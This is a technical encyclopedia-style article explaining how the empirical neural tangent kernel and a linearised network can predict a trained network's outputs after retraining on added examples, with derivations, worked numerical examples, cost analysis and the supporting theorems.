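# Predicting how a neural network changes when retrained on extra data, with a linear approximation built from its empirical neural tangent kernel

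## Retraining, kernels and the linearised network

Linearised retraining prediction estimates what a trained neural network would output if it were trained again with extra examples in its data, without doing the retraining. It replaces the network with a simpler model that agrees with it near its current weights, and for which the result of further training has an exact formula. The main ingredient of the formula is the empirical neural tangent kernel (empirical NTK), a matrix of inner products between the network's gradients. Researchers have used these predictions to choose which images to send to annotators and to estimate the value of individual training examples. It is harder to judge how far to trust the predictions, because the simpler model and the network can diverge as training proceeds.

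### Networks, losses and residuals

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a fixed nonlinear function. $\theta$ is the list of all the weights in the network, which has millions of entries for an ordinary image classifier. The width of a layer is the number of units in it.

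Training means using examples to set a network's weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) break a training run into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. They point out that we can inspect all four, as well as every weight at every moment. The outcome is hard to predict because these parts interact nonlinearly over many steps.

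For the purposes of retraining prediction the dataset is a list of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the objective is usually the squared loss,

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\big)^2 .$$

The residual on example $i$ is $r_i = y_i - f(x_i;\theta)$, the label minus the current output. Cross-entropy is a more common loss for classifiers, but the squared loss gives equations that can be solved on paper.

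The learning rule is gradient descent or a variant of it. It computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out the version that looks at one example at a time. Up to constants it is

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta+\eta\, r_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),$$

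where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$ is the gradient of the output, a list with one entry per weight recording how much the output would move if that weight moved a little. Each example therefore pulls on the weights in the direction of its own output gradient, with a force proportional to its residual. An example that the network already fits exactly exerts no pull at all. After training to convergence on the old data, then, nearly all of the initial pull comes from whatever is new.

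### The price of one retraining run per candidate

The problem is clearest in active learning, where labels are expensive and the model helps choose which unlabelled examples a human should label next. A sensible criterion is to pick the examples that would change the model most if added to the training set. Criteria of this sort are called look-ahead acquisition. Applied literally, they require adding one candidate, retraining the network, recording its new outputs, then discarding it and starting over with the next candidate.

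In *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) draw 6,000 candidates in each round of selection on three standard image collections: SVHN, which holds photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Retraining the network once for each candidate would take 6,000 runs before any labelling, or more than four days per round if a run took one minute. The candidates' labels are unknown at this stage, so averaging over every possible label would take 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 and 600,000 on CIFAR-100. Mohamadi and colleagues try only the label to which the current network gives the highest probability, which brings the count back to 6,000, still far too many to be practical.

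Some earlier methods save computation by scoring each candidate on the size of the first gradient step it would cause. Mohamadi and colleagues object that a large change in the weights may barely alter the outputs that matter, and that one step is a poor guide to the result of a full training run. Look-ahead acquisition needs the network's outputs at the end of retraining, on inputs other than the candidate itself.

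### Continuing or starting again

Retraining on extra data can mean a warm start, which continues training from the weights the network reached on the old data, or a cold start, which trains on the enlarged dataset from new random weights. A prediction that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, give the example of a social media company that may receive millions of new posts a day and needs its recommendation and moderation models to be current. Most of today's dataset was also in yesterday's, so starting from yesterday's weights, or warm-starting, should save computation. Practitioners routinely and successfully warm-start on convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the same lowest loss. Neural networks are not convex in their weights, and Ash and Adams found that warm-started ones tend to fit the training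 data equally well but do worse on unseen data. Common practice in active learning is therefore to reinitialise and train from scratch after every round of labelling, even though this takes more computation.

Cold starts begin from random weights, so two cold starts on identical data give two different networks. A single predicted number must therefore refer either to one particular network or to the average over the possible ones. Warm starts vary less because their starting weights are known, though the random order of the training examples still causes some variation. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that warm and cold starts give the same function in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but this is not guaranteed for networks of ordinary size.

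### Replacing the network by its tangent

Near any given weights $\theta_0$, a smooth function of the weights looks like a straight line or, with many weights, a flat plane. Writing that down gives the first-order Taylor expansion of the network:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The weights $\theta_0$ are the expansion point and $f_{\text{lin}}$ is the linearised network. The first term is the output at $\theta_0$, which stays fixed during training. The second term multiplies the change in each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight, and adds up the products.

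A network with only two weights shows what the expansion keeps and what it loses. Let $f(x;a,w)=a\cdot\max(0,wx)$, with expansion point $a=1$, $w=2$. At the input $x=3$ the output is 6. Its gradient is $(6,3)$: six units of output per unit of $a$, three per unit of $w$. So

$$f_{\text{lin}}(3;a,w)=6+6(a-1)+3(w-2).$$

If both weights increase by 0.1, the real network outputs 6.93 and the linearised one outputs 6.9. If both increase by 1, the real network outputs 18 and the linearised one outputs 15. The difference comes from the product of the two weight changes, which the linear expansion drops. It is negligible while both changes are small, and it grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights.

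The linearised network is linear only in its weights. It is as nonlinear in the input $x$ as the original network, because the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ depends on $x$ through all the layers. Simon and colleagues contrast it with the deep linear network, which theorists also often study. That network has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so it is linear in its input but highly nonlinear in its weights.

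The expansion point determines which kind of retraining the linearised network can approximate. Random initial weights suit a cold start, strictly one from the same random draw, and weights trained on the old data suit a warm start. Pretrained weights, learned on another, usually much larger dataset before the network is adapted to the task, fall between the two. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) considers whether pretrained weights can replace random ones in defining the kernel, in the context of Data Shapley, a method that values a training example by its average effect on performance across many subsets of the data.

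### Gradients as features, kernels as similarities

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of features, each with its own coefficient. In the linearised network, the features of an input $x$ are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, and the coefficients are the changes in the weights, $\theta-\theta_0$. Minimising the squared loss then reduces to ordinary linear regression, as the online explainer *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* points out.

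It is an awkward regression, though, with millions of features and perhaps a thousand examples. Kernel methods get round this by never handling the features one by one. A kernel is a function of two inputs that returns the inner product of their feature vectors, a single number that serves as a measure of similarity. For a dataset of $n$ examples these numbers fill an $n\times n$ table with a row and a column for each example. With gradients as features, the kernel is

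$$\Theta_0(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

In the two-weight network the gradient at $x=1$ is $(2,1)$, so the similarity between the inputs 3 and 1 is $6\cdot2+3\cdot1=15$. At $x=-1$ the output is zero and stays zero under small changes to either weight, so the gradient is $(0,0)$ and the similarity to every other input is zero.

Suppose the label at $x=1$ is 3. The network outputs 2 there, so the residual is 1, and a gradient step of size 0.01 on this example changes the weights by $(0.02,0.01)$. To first order, the output at $x=3$ changes by the step size times the residual times the kernel value, $0.01\cdot1\cdot15=0.15$; the actual change is 0.1506. A large kernel entry means that correcting the output on one example also changes the output on the other substantially. An entry of zero means that, for the linearised network, training on one example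 doesn't change the output on the other. Photographs that look alike to a person need not have a large kernel entry, and the kernel can rank pairs quite differently before and after training.

Kernel regression uses the table to make predictions. It gives each training example a coefficient, and corrects the starting output on a new input by a sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by the corresponding coefficient. It solves for all the coefficients together, so that the corrected outputs match the labels on the whole training set. Two near-duplicate examples therefore share one correction, whereas adding up their separate effects would count it twice. Extending the dataset by one example adds one row and one column to the table without changing the rest, which makes a kernel an attractive substitute for 6,000 training runs.

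When the network has several outputs, the kernel has a block of numbers for each pair of examples instead of a single number. For $N$ examples and $O$ classes, *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) gives the size of the full matrix as $NO\times NO$. With a thousand examples and ten classes, the matrix has a hundred million entries, each an inner product over all the weights.

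### Two kernels that share a name

The kernel above is that of an actual network with a finite set of weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, call it empirical because it depends on the random draw of those weights. One can compute it at any weights, including trained ones, where it partly reflects what the network has learned.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that as the hidden layers of a randomly initialised network grow wider, its empirical NTK converges to a fixed limit, the infinite-width NTK. For fully connected networks, this limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and it can be computed by a recursion over the layers without building a network. It is the same for every random initialisation, stays constant throughout training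 and contains no information about the labels. The empirical NTK of a finite network varies between initialisations and changes as the weights move.

Many papers use "the NTK" for the infinite-width limit, while others use it for the finite-width version. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) uses "finite width NTK" for the kernel that Lee and colleagues call empirical. The distinction matters in practice. Mohamadi and colleagues describe the infinite-width kernel as a mediocre proxy for the training of a finite network, and add that if it were a good one, nobody would need the network.

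### Lazy training and feature learning

Every smooth network stays close to its linearisation for the first few steps of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave the name "lazy training" to the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. The weights then move so little that the empirical NTK remains almost constant, but the outputs can still change a great deal because millions of tiny weight changes add up.

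Large width is the best-known way to reach this regime, but Chizat and colleagues attribute the effect to scale. If a model's output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant, a tiny change in the weights is enough to move the output to the label, and the model's gradients barely change over so short a distance. This scaling makes almost any parametric model lazy, whether wide or narrow.

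In feature learning, by contrast, the gradients change substantially during training, and so does the empirical NTK. The term has no settled definition, but Simon and colleagues report agreement that, at a minimum, the network's hidden activations on a given input must move away from their initial values. They compare the two regimes to a material that springs back from a small force with its internal structure intact but deforms permanently under a larger one. Infinitely wide networks can be in either regime, because shrinking the final layer's output faster as width grows forces the weights to move further. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, observes that the kernels of realistic finite networks do change during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why wide networks converge but nothing about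 feature learning.

### From a theory of training to a substitute for it

Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel to describe gradient descent as a movement of the function that the network computes, since the loss is convex in the function but far from convex in the weights. In 2019, Lee and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks, trained with a small enough step size, follow nearly the same path as their linearisations in the weights, with a gap that shrinks as width grows.

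In both papers the expansion point is the random initialisation and the dataset is fixed. Mohamadi and colleagues changed both in 2022. They expanded around the weights of a network already trained on the labelled data, added a candidate example to the kernel matrix, and used the linearised network's output to approximate the retrained network's. Their theorem covers only infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, they offer the intuition that one added example should move a trained network only a short way, so a local approximation may work for local retraining even where the infinite-width kernel is a poor match.

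## How the retrained network is predicted

The prediction uses an exact solution for how the linearised network trains. The network's gradients stay fixed at their values at the expansion point, so its training equations are linear and can be solved in a few lines of algebra. The same solution applies to a first training run and a later retraining, which differ only in the expansion point and the dataset.

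### Training the linearised network to the end

Let $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their labels. Let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients at the expansion point, one per training example. The kernel matrix is then $K=\Theta(X,X)=GG^\top$, and $\Theta(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between an input $x$ and each training example. Let $\omega=\theta-\theta_0$ be the displacement of the weights.

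Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which turns the training run into a smooth motion in time $t$. The update rule given earlier becomes

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=\eta\,G^\top r(t).$$

A small displacement $d\omega$ changes the training outputs by $G\,d\omega$ and lowers the residuals by the same amount. Hence

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta\,K\,r(t),\qquad r(t)=e^{-\eta Kt}\,r(0).$$

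The matrix exponential describes how patterns of residuals across the training set, given by the eigenvectors of $K$, each shrink exponentially at a rate of $\eta$ times their eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear early, while those with tiny eigenvalues can outlast any practical training run.

The output at an arbitrary input $x$ moves at the rate $\eta\,\Theta(x,X)\,r(t)$. Integrating this from the start of training to time $t$ gives

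$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Lee and colleagues give this solution and the matching one for the weights. For gradient descent with finite steps, they replace $e^{-\eta Kt}$ with $(I-\eta K)^i$ after $i$ steps. The run then converges only if $\eta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is below 2, because above that value the error along the corresponding eigenvector grows at every step.

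If every eigenvalue is positive, the exponential dies away as $t$ grows, leaving

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

This is the kernel regression described earlier, with the coefficients now explicit: they are the entries of $K^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$. The step size has dropped out.

The formula requires $K$ to be invertible. Zhao writes that if $K$ is positive definite, some change in the weights can correct any pattern of residuals on the training set. The two-weight network from the previous section doesn't meet this condition. Its gradients at the inputs 1 and 3 are $(2,1)$ and $(6,3)$, which point the same way, so the kernel matrix has rows $(5,15)$ and $(15,45)$ and its determinant is zero. In the linearised network, any change in the weights changes the output at 3 by three times as much as the output at 1, so the network can't fit labels that require these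 changes to be in a different ratio.

At the end of training, the displacement is $\omega=G^\top K^{-1}r(0)$, the shortest one that fits all the labels. Any procedure that moves the weights only along combinations of the training gradients and ends with every label fitted reaches the same displacement, so training on small random batches does too. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step separately for each weight, take steps outside these combinations and generally end somewhere else.

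### Expanding around the trained weights

Suppose now that a network $f$ has finished training on the old data $(X,Y)$, and let $(X^+,Y^+)$ be the old data together with some new examples. Mohamadi and colleagues take the trained weights as the expansion point and put the enlarged dataset into the limit formula:

$$f^+(x)=f(x)+\Theta(x,X^+)\,\Theta(X^+,X^+)^{-1}\big(Y^+-f(X^+)\big).$$

This is the linearised retraining prediction. The right-hand side uses only the network's current outputs and its gradients at the trained weights, along with the labels. If a new example has no label yet, a guessed label is used instead.

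Taken literally, the formula describes a warm start trained to convergence with the squared loss. For a cold start, $f_0$ and its kernel replace $f$ and $\Theta$.

If the network fits its old data, the residual vector on the right is zero except in the entries for the new examples. The old examples still affect the prediction because they remain in the kernel matrix, which keeps the predicted outputs on those examples fixed.

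### Adding a single example

Inverting a fresh matrix for each of thousands of candidates would be wasteful, because the matrices differ only in their last row and column. Let $x'$ be the new input. Write $k=\Theta(X,x')$ for the kernel values between the old data and the new point, and $c=\Theta(x',x')$ for the kernel value of the new point with itself. Let $r$ be the residuals on the old data and $r'$ the residual on the new point. The coefficients $a$ (one per old example) and $b$ (for the new one) have to satisfy

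$$Ka+kb=r,\qquad k^\top a+cb=r'.$$

The left-hand equation gives $a=K^{-1}r-vb$, where $v=K^{-1}k$. Substituting this into the other equation and solving for $b$ gives

$$b=\frac{r'-v^\top r}{u},\qquad u=c-k^\top v.$$

The predicted output is $f(x)+\Theta(x,X)a+\Theta(x,x')b$, or, after collecting terms,

$$f^+(x)=f(x)+\Theta(x,X)K^{-1}r+\frac{\big(\Theta(x,x')-\Theta(x,X)v\big)\big(r'-v^\top r\big)}{u}.$$

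$K$ now needs to be inverted only once for all candidates. The term $\Theta(x,X)K^{-1}r$ is the same for every candidate because it doesn't involve $x'$. It is the change that would come from training longer on the old data alone, so leaving it out isolates the effect of the new example.

Mohamadi and colleagues define $v$ as $Kk$, without the inverse, in both the preprint and the conference paper. This looks like a misprint, because their definition of $u$ in the same sentence has the inverse in the right place. Code that follows the printed definition of $v$ gives wrong answers.

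The case $r=0$, where the network already fits its old data, is the easiest to interpret. The formula reduces to

$$f^+(x)-f(x)=\frac{\Theta(x,x')-\Theta(x,X)v}{u}\;r'.$$

The entries of $v$ are the coefficients that best approximate the new example's gradient as a linear combination of the old examples' gradients. The residual of this approximation is perpendicular to every old gradient. The number $u$ is the residual's squared length, and the numerator is its inner product with the gradient at $x$. Because the residual is perpendicular to the old gradients, moving the weights along it does not change the outputs on the old examples, to first order. The linearised network moves in that direction just far enough to fit the new label.

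The size of the effect therefore depends on how wrong the network currently is on the new example, how much the test input's gradient overlaps with the part of the new example's gradient that the old data doesn't cover, and how large that part is. When $u$ is small, the new example is nearly redundant, and retraining on it changes the network little if its label agrees with the current output. If the label disagrees, the weights must move far to fit it, and a local approximation is least reliable for such large changes.

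### A worked example

Take one old example with $K=2$, and a new one with $k=1$ and $c=2$. The test input has kernel value 1 with the old example and 1.5 with the new one. The network fits the old example exactly, so $r=0$, and its output on the new one is too low by $r'=1$. Then

$$v=\tfrac12,\qquad u=2-1\cdot\tfrac12=1.5,\qquad f^+(x)-f(x)=\frac{1.5-1\cdot 0.5}{1.5}\cdot 1=0.667.$$

Solving the full two-by-two system gives the same answer, with coefficients of $-\tfrac13$ for the old example and $\tfrac23$ for the new one. The old output changes by $2\cdot(-\tfrac13)+1\cdot\tfrac23=0$ and the new one by $1\cdot(-\tfrac13)+2\cdot\tfrac23=1$, as required.

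Leaving the old example out of the calculation gives $1.5/2=0.75$, which is too high because training on the new example alone would raise the output on the old one by 0.5, and correcting this undoes some of the rise at the test input. A single gradient step at learning rate 0.1 raises the test output by $0.1\cdot1.5\cdot1=0.15$, less than a quarter of the final change. A second step adds only 0.11, because the residual on the new example has shrunk to 0.8 and the output on the old example is now 0.1 above its label, so correcting it lowers the test output slightly.

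The solution at time $t$ also predicts the network's outputs before training converges. The matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the test output rises by $0.417\,(1-e^{-3\eta t})+0.25\,(1-e^{-\eta t})$, which is 0.55 at $\eta t=1$. The old example's output rises as much as 0.19 above its label before returning to it. Stopping retraining early therefore leaves the outputs on the old data slightly changed, which the limit formula doesn't show.

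If training on the old example had stopped with a residual of 0.2 instead of zero, the prediction would be 0.7, with 0.1 coming from finishing that training and 0.6 from the new example. In the original case, using the misprinted $v=Kk=2$ would give $(1.5-2)/1.5=-0.33$, so the formula would predict that the output falls when it should rise.

### One kernel for many classes

A classifier has one output, or logit, per class, so the full kernel matrix has $NO$ rows for $N$ examples and $O$ classes. Most practical work replaces it with an $N\times N$ matrix.

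The usual shortcut is the single-logit kernel, which uses the gradients of only one output. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) justifies it for networks whose output-layer weights are random. The expected kernel is then zero between different classes and the same for every class, so the large regression splits into $O$ separate regressions that share one matrix. The networks in that paper met this condition, since even the pretrained ones had freshly randomised output layers. Mohamadi and colleagues use the same kernel on networks that have already been trained, whose output layers are no longer random, so the shortcut is an approximation without that justification.

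With this simplification, each class's residual changes only that class's output. An example labelled "cat" changes the cat output through its cat residual and the dog output through its dog residual. With the full kernel, the cat residual can also change the dog output.

The same three researchers returned to the question in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*. Their pseudo-NTK uses the gradient of the sum of all the logits, divided by the square root of their number:

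$$\hat\Theta(x_1,x_2)=\nabla_\theta\Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt O}\sum_{i=1}^{O}f^{(i)}(x_1)\Big]\cdot\nabla_\theta\Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt O}\sum_{i=1}^{O}f^{(i)}(x_2)\Big].$$

For a pair of examples whose full block has rows $(2,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,1)$, the single-logit kernel gives 2 or 1, depending on the logit, and the pseudo-NTK gives $(2-0.5-0.5+1)/2=1$. In a randomly initialised network the two approximations have the same distribution, because a normalised sum of random Gaussian weight vectors has the same distribution as each vector. The researchers expect the pseudo-NTK to be the more sensible choice once training has begun and no single logit is representative.

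For fully connected networks of width $n$ at random initialisation, the relative difference between the pseudo-NTK and the full kernel provably shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and so does the difference between their regression predictions. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, so experiments compared the two kernels on four architectures and a thousand CIFAR-10 images, at intervals over 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In networks of practical size, the full kernel's entries between classes were far from zero, and the two kernels became less similar during training by several measures. The difference between their predictions had nevertheless almost vanished after 50 epochs.

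The researchers call this surprising and leave it unexplained, but the prediction formula suggests a partial explanation. Once a network has fitted the examples in the regression, their residuals are close to zero, so any kernel returns roughly the network's current output. Agreement between the kernels is more informative when new examples with real residuals enter, as in look-ahead active learning. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pseudo-NTK gave the same accuracy as the full kernel in that setting and took about 15% as long. Both findings compare kernels with each other, not with a retrained network.

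Dropping the class blocks reduces memory by a factor of $O^2$ and computation by up to $O^3$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the full kernel in double precision takes about 1.8 terabytes, and the pseudo-NTK takes about 18 gigabytes.

*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, from November 2026, still uses single-logit kernels, built from the first logit at pretrained weights, for the language models BERT and Llama-2 and the image classifier ResNet-18. Its regression also omits the term $f(x)$ and fits the labels instead of the residuals, as if the starting network output zero for every input.

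### Computing the entries

The direct way to compute the kernel entries is to store all the gradients and take their inner products. For a network with 11 million weights and a thousand examples, the gradients take up 44 gigabytes in single precision, not counting the gradients for any candidates.

Jacobian-vector products avoid the need to store the gradients. A Jacobian-vector product is the rate at which the network's output changes when the weights move in a given direction. Automatic differentiation software computes it in roughly the time of a forward pass, without forming the gradient explicitly. If the direction is the gradient at $x_2$, which one backward pass supplies, the product evaluated at $x_1$ is exactly the kernel entry for the pair. The full kernel on CIFAR-10 takes $25\times10^{10}$ products and the pseudo-NTK takes $25\times10^{8}$. Methods that exploit the structure of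 each layer, such as those in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, reduce the time needed to compute the full kernel but not the memory needed to store it.

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch, so the network's output on one photograph depends on the others in its batch. An example then has no single gradient, and a kernel matrix computed from different batches may not be a matrix of inner products. Mohamadi and colleagues freeze the running statistics that the network has accumulated, so each output depends only on one input and the weights, and the matrix stays positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues). Ordinary retraining would keep updating those statistics, so the prediction is for a slightly different procedure from the one practitioners run.

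### Near-duplicates and the ridge

Real datasets contain examples with almost the same gradient. $K$ then has eigenvalues close to zero, and its inverse magnifies small disagreements between labels. In the worked example, if the new point nearly duplicates the old one, with $k=1.99$, then $u$ is about 0.02. Correcting a residual of 1 on the new point takes coefficients of about $-50$ on the old point and $+50$ on the new one. If the test input has kernel values of 1 with the old point and 1.1 with the new one, its output moves by 5.3. A real network is unlikely to change this much when trained on two near-identical images with conflicting labels.

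The standard remedy is to add a ridge, a positive number $\beta$, to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. With $\beta=0.1$, the test output changes by 0.71. The output on the new point rises by 0.53 and the output on the old one by 0.44, so the outputs on these two near-duplicates end up between their labels.

A ridge also corresponds to a definite change in training. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, add the penalty $\tfrac12\beta\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the squared loss, where $\theta_0$ is the expansion point. The linearised network then converges to

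$$f(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,(K+\beta I)^{-1}\big(Y-f(X)\big).$$

At the end of training, the gradients of the squared error and the penalty cancel, so $G^\top(r-G\omega)=\beta\omega$. Solving for $\omega$ gives $\omega=G^\top(K+\beta I)^{-1}r$. Statistically, $\beta$ is the variance of random noise in the labels, so a larger $\beta$ means treating each label as less reliable. When $\beta$ is positive, $K+\beta I$ always has an inverse.

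The prediction matches training only if the real run has the same penalty, which pulls the weights towards their starting values. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero, and many retraining runs have no penalty at all. In those cases the ridge is a numerical safeguard, and a large one makes the predicted change smaller than the real one.

*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* bounds how far its data values can shift when training stops at a finite time instead of continuing indefinitely. The bound shrinks exponentially with training time, at a rate set by the ridge. Without a ridge, the rate depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of each subset's kernel matrix, which can be arbitrarily small, so no single bound covers all datasets. The theory lets the ridge grow with the number of examples in the subset, but the experiments fix it at 0.01. The effect of that value depends on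 the scale of the kernel's diagonal, which varies from one network to another.

### Classification losses

Everything so far assumes the squared loss. Cross-entropy first turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and the pull of each example is its label minus its predicted probabilities. Under gradient flow the outputs of the linearised network still follow an exact equation,

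$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\eta\,\Theta(x,X)\big(Y-\mathrm{softmax}(f_t(X))\big),$$

but the softmax makes it nonlinear, and no matrix exponential solves it. A numerical solver has to trace the path. The softmax also ties the classes together, so the problem no longer splits into one regression per class even with a single-logit kernel.

There is a worse difficulty at the end of the path. The usual label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the others, and a softmax reaches those values only with infinite logits. The linearised network therefore never settles, and there is no limit to write down. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identify two ways to restore one. One is the penalty on distance from the starting weights. The other is label smoothing, which gives every class a small positive target probability. With the penalty, the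 trained logits $z$ on the training inputs solve

$$z=f(X)+\tfrac1\beta\,K\big(Y-\mathrm{softmax}(z)\big),$$

and the prediction elsewhere is $f(x)+\tfrac1\beta\,\Theta(x,X)\big(Y-\mathrm{softmax}(z)\big)$. The unknown $z$ stands on both sides, so the solution is implicit and a computer has to search for it. The coefficients come from the errors that remain at the end of training and not, as with the squared loss, from the errors at the start.

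Under cross-entropy, the penalty therefore strongly affects the predicted logit. For a single example with $c=2$, a two-class label and a starting logit of 0, the trained logit is 2.13 with $\beta=0.1$ and 3.91 with $\beta=0.01$. Squared loss with a target of 1 gives 0.952 and 0.995 for the same two values of $\beta$. Predicting the retrained network under cross-entropy requires knowing how strongly the real training run restrains the weights, or how long it runs.

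Plenk and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones and tracked its empirical NTK. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels. Label smoothing made it converge, though to values noticeably different from its initial ones, and a penalty of 0.01 kept it almost constant.

Mohamadi and colleagues avoid the problem by training the classifier itself with the squared loss, with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. They cite earlier work that found this as effective as cross-entropy with a suitable learning rate. In their own comparison, cross-entropy was more accurate at first, but the squared loss soon caught up. The real network has to be trained with the squared loss because a network trained with cross-entropy may give a logit of 12 for the correct class. The squared-loss formula would treat this as a residual of $-11$ and predict that retraining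 pulls the logit down to 1.

### Several examples at once

For a batch of new inputs $X'$, the quantities $k$, $v$ and $u$ become matrices: $B=\Theta(X,X')$, $V=K^{-1}B$ and $S=\Theta(X',X')-B^\top V$. The prediction keeps its form:

$$f^+(x)=f(x)+\Theta(x,X)K^{-1}r+\big(\Theta(x,X')-\Theta(x,X)V\big)\,S^{-1}\big(r'-V^\top r\big).$$

As long as the kernel stays fixed, adding examples one at a time in any order gives the same result as adding them together. But their combined effect is not generally the sum of their separate effects. In the worked example, adding the new point once raises the test output by 0.667, and adding it twice also raises it by 0.667 (with a tiny ridge, since duplicates make the kernel matrix singular). Mohamadi and colleagues score candidates one at a time and label the thousand with the highest scores. This ignores the overlap between examples, although they report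 that it works well without an extra rule to keep the batch diverse.

When annotators return labels quickly, the calculation can include each one as it arrives, because the block formula updates the inverse without recomputing it from scratch. The network's weights and the gradients in the kernel stay fixed throughout. After a substantial number of additions, the real network needs to be trained again.

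Trying different labels for one candidate also takes little extra computation, because the label affects only $r'$, while $v$, $u$ and all the kernel values depend on the inputs alone. With a single-logit kernel, testing all ten labels therefore takes only a little more computation than testing the most likely one.

### What the calculation costs

Let $L$ be the number of labelled examples, $U$ the number of unlabelled candidates, $P$ the number of weights and $E$ the number of epochs in a training run. Retraining once takes on the order of $LPE$ operations, so retraining once for each candidate takes $O(LUPE)$. For the kernel method, Mohamadi and colleagues add up the first four lines of this table.

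| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Kernel between candidates and labelled examples | $LUP$ |
| Kernel among labelled examples | $L^2P$ |
| Inverting the labelled kernel matrix | $L^3$ |
| Matrix products for all candidates | $UL^2$ |
| Kernel among the candidates themselves | $U^2P$ |
| Combining these for every pair of candidates | $U^2L$ |

Networks of this kind have more weights than examples, so the first two lines account for most of the computation, and the total is $O(LUP+L^2P)$. When there are more candidates than labelled examples, this is about $E$ times less computation than retraining. If the labelled set is very large, the $L^2P$ term is the larger one, and by this count the method no longer takes less computation than retraining once $L$ exceeds $UE$. Iterative solvers, which never form the whole inverse, reduce the total to $O(\max(PL\sqrt L,\,PU\sqrt U))$.

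That count omits the last two lines of the table. Predicting how each candidate would change the outputs on all the others requires the kernel value $\Theta(x,x')$ in the update formula for every pair of candidates. At the start of the CIFAR-10 experiments, with 1,000 labelled images and 6,000 candidates, this comes to 36 million pairs, compared with 6 million between candidates and labelled images and 1 million among the labelled images.

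Yet when Mohamadi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, it was more than 100 times faster than retraining for 15 epochs per candidate. Operation counts alone would not predict this. With 100 labelled images and 4,000 candidates, there are 16 million pairs among the candidates alone, while retraining processes an image only 6 million times. The method is probably faster because the symbol $P$ stands for two very different amounts of computation. An inner product of two stored gradients takes one multiplication per weight, and a graphics processor does millions of these multiplications together. A training step takes many more multiplications per weight, because it runs forwards and backwards through a convolutional network that reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and thousands of separate training runs cannot share that work.

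The kernel calculation still takes more computation than methods that don't predict the retrained network. For example, ranking candidates by the current network's uncertainty takes one pass over the pool, or $O(UP)$ operations, with no matrix to build or invert.

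## What is proved, and under which assumptions

The closed-form prediction assumes that the gradients stay fixed, so its accuracy for a real network depends on how little they change. Some theorems bound this change for networks with wide layers, while others assume that the network's output is scaled up or that training penalises movement away from the starting weights. Few cover the most important case for retraining, an ordinary network that has finished training and then receives a little more data.

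### Wide networks

Lee and colleagues take a fully connected network with hidden layers of width $n$, linearise it around its random initial weights and train both models on the same data. They prove that at any input $x$ of length at most 1,

$$\sup_{t\ge 0}\big|f_t(x)-f_{\text{lin},t}(x)\big|=O\big(n^{-1/2}\big),$$

with probability as close to 1 as desired over the random draw of the weights. The left-hand side is the largest gap at any time in the run, and the $O$ notation hides a constant that doesn't depend on the width. Making the layers four times as wide therefore halves the bound. The conditions are:

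- The hidden layers have equal widths, or widths that keep a fixed ratio as they grow.
- No two training inputs coincide, and the smallest eigenvalue $\mu$ of the infinite-width NTK on the training set is above zero.
- The activation function has a bounded derivative without jumps.
- Training uses the squared loss, and every step uses the whole dataset.
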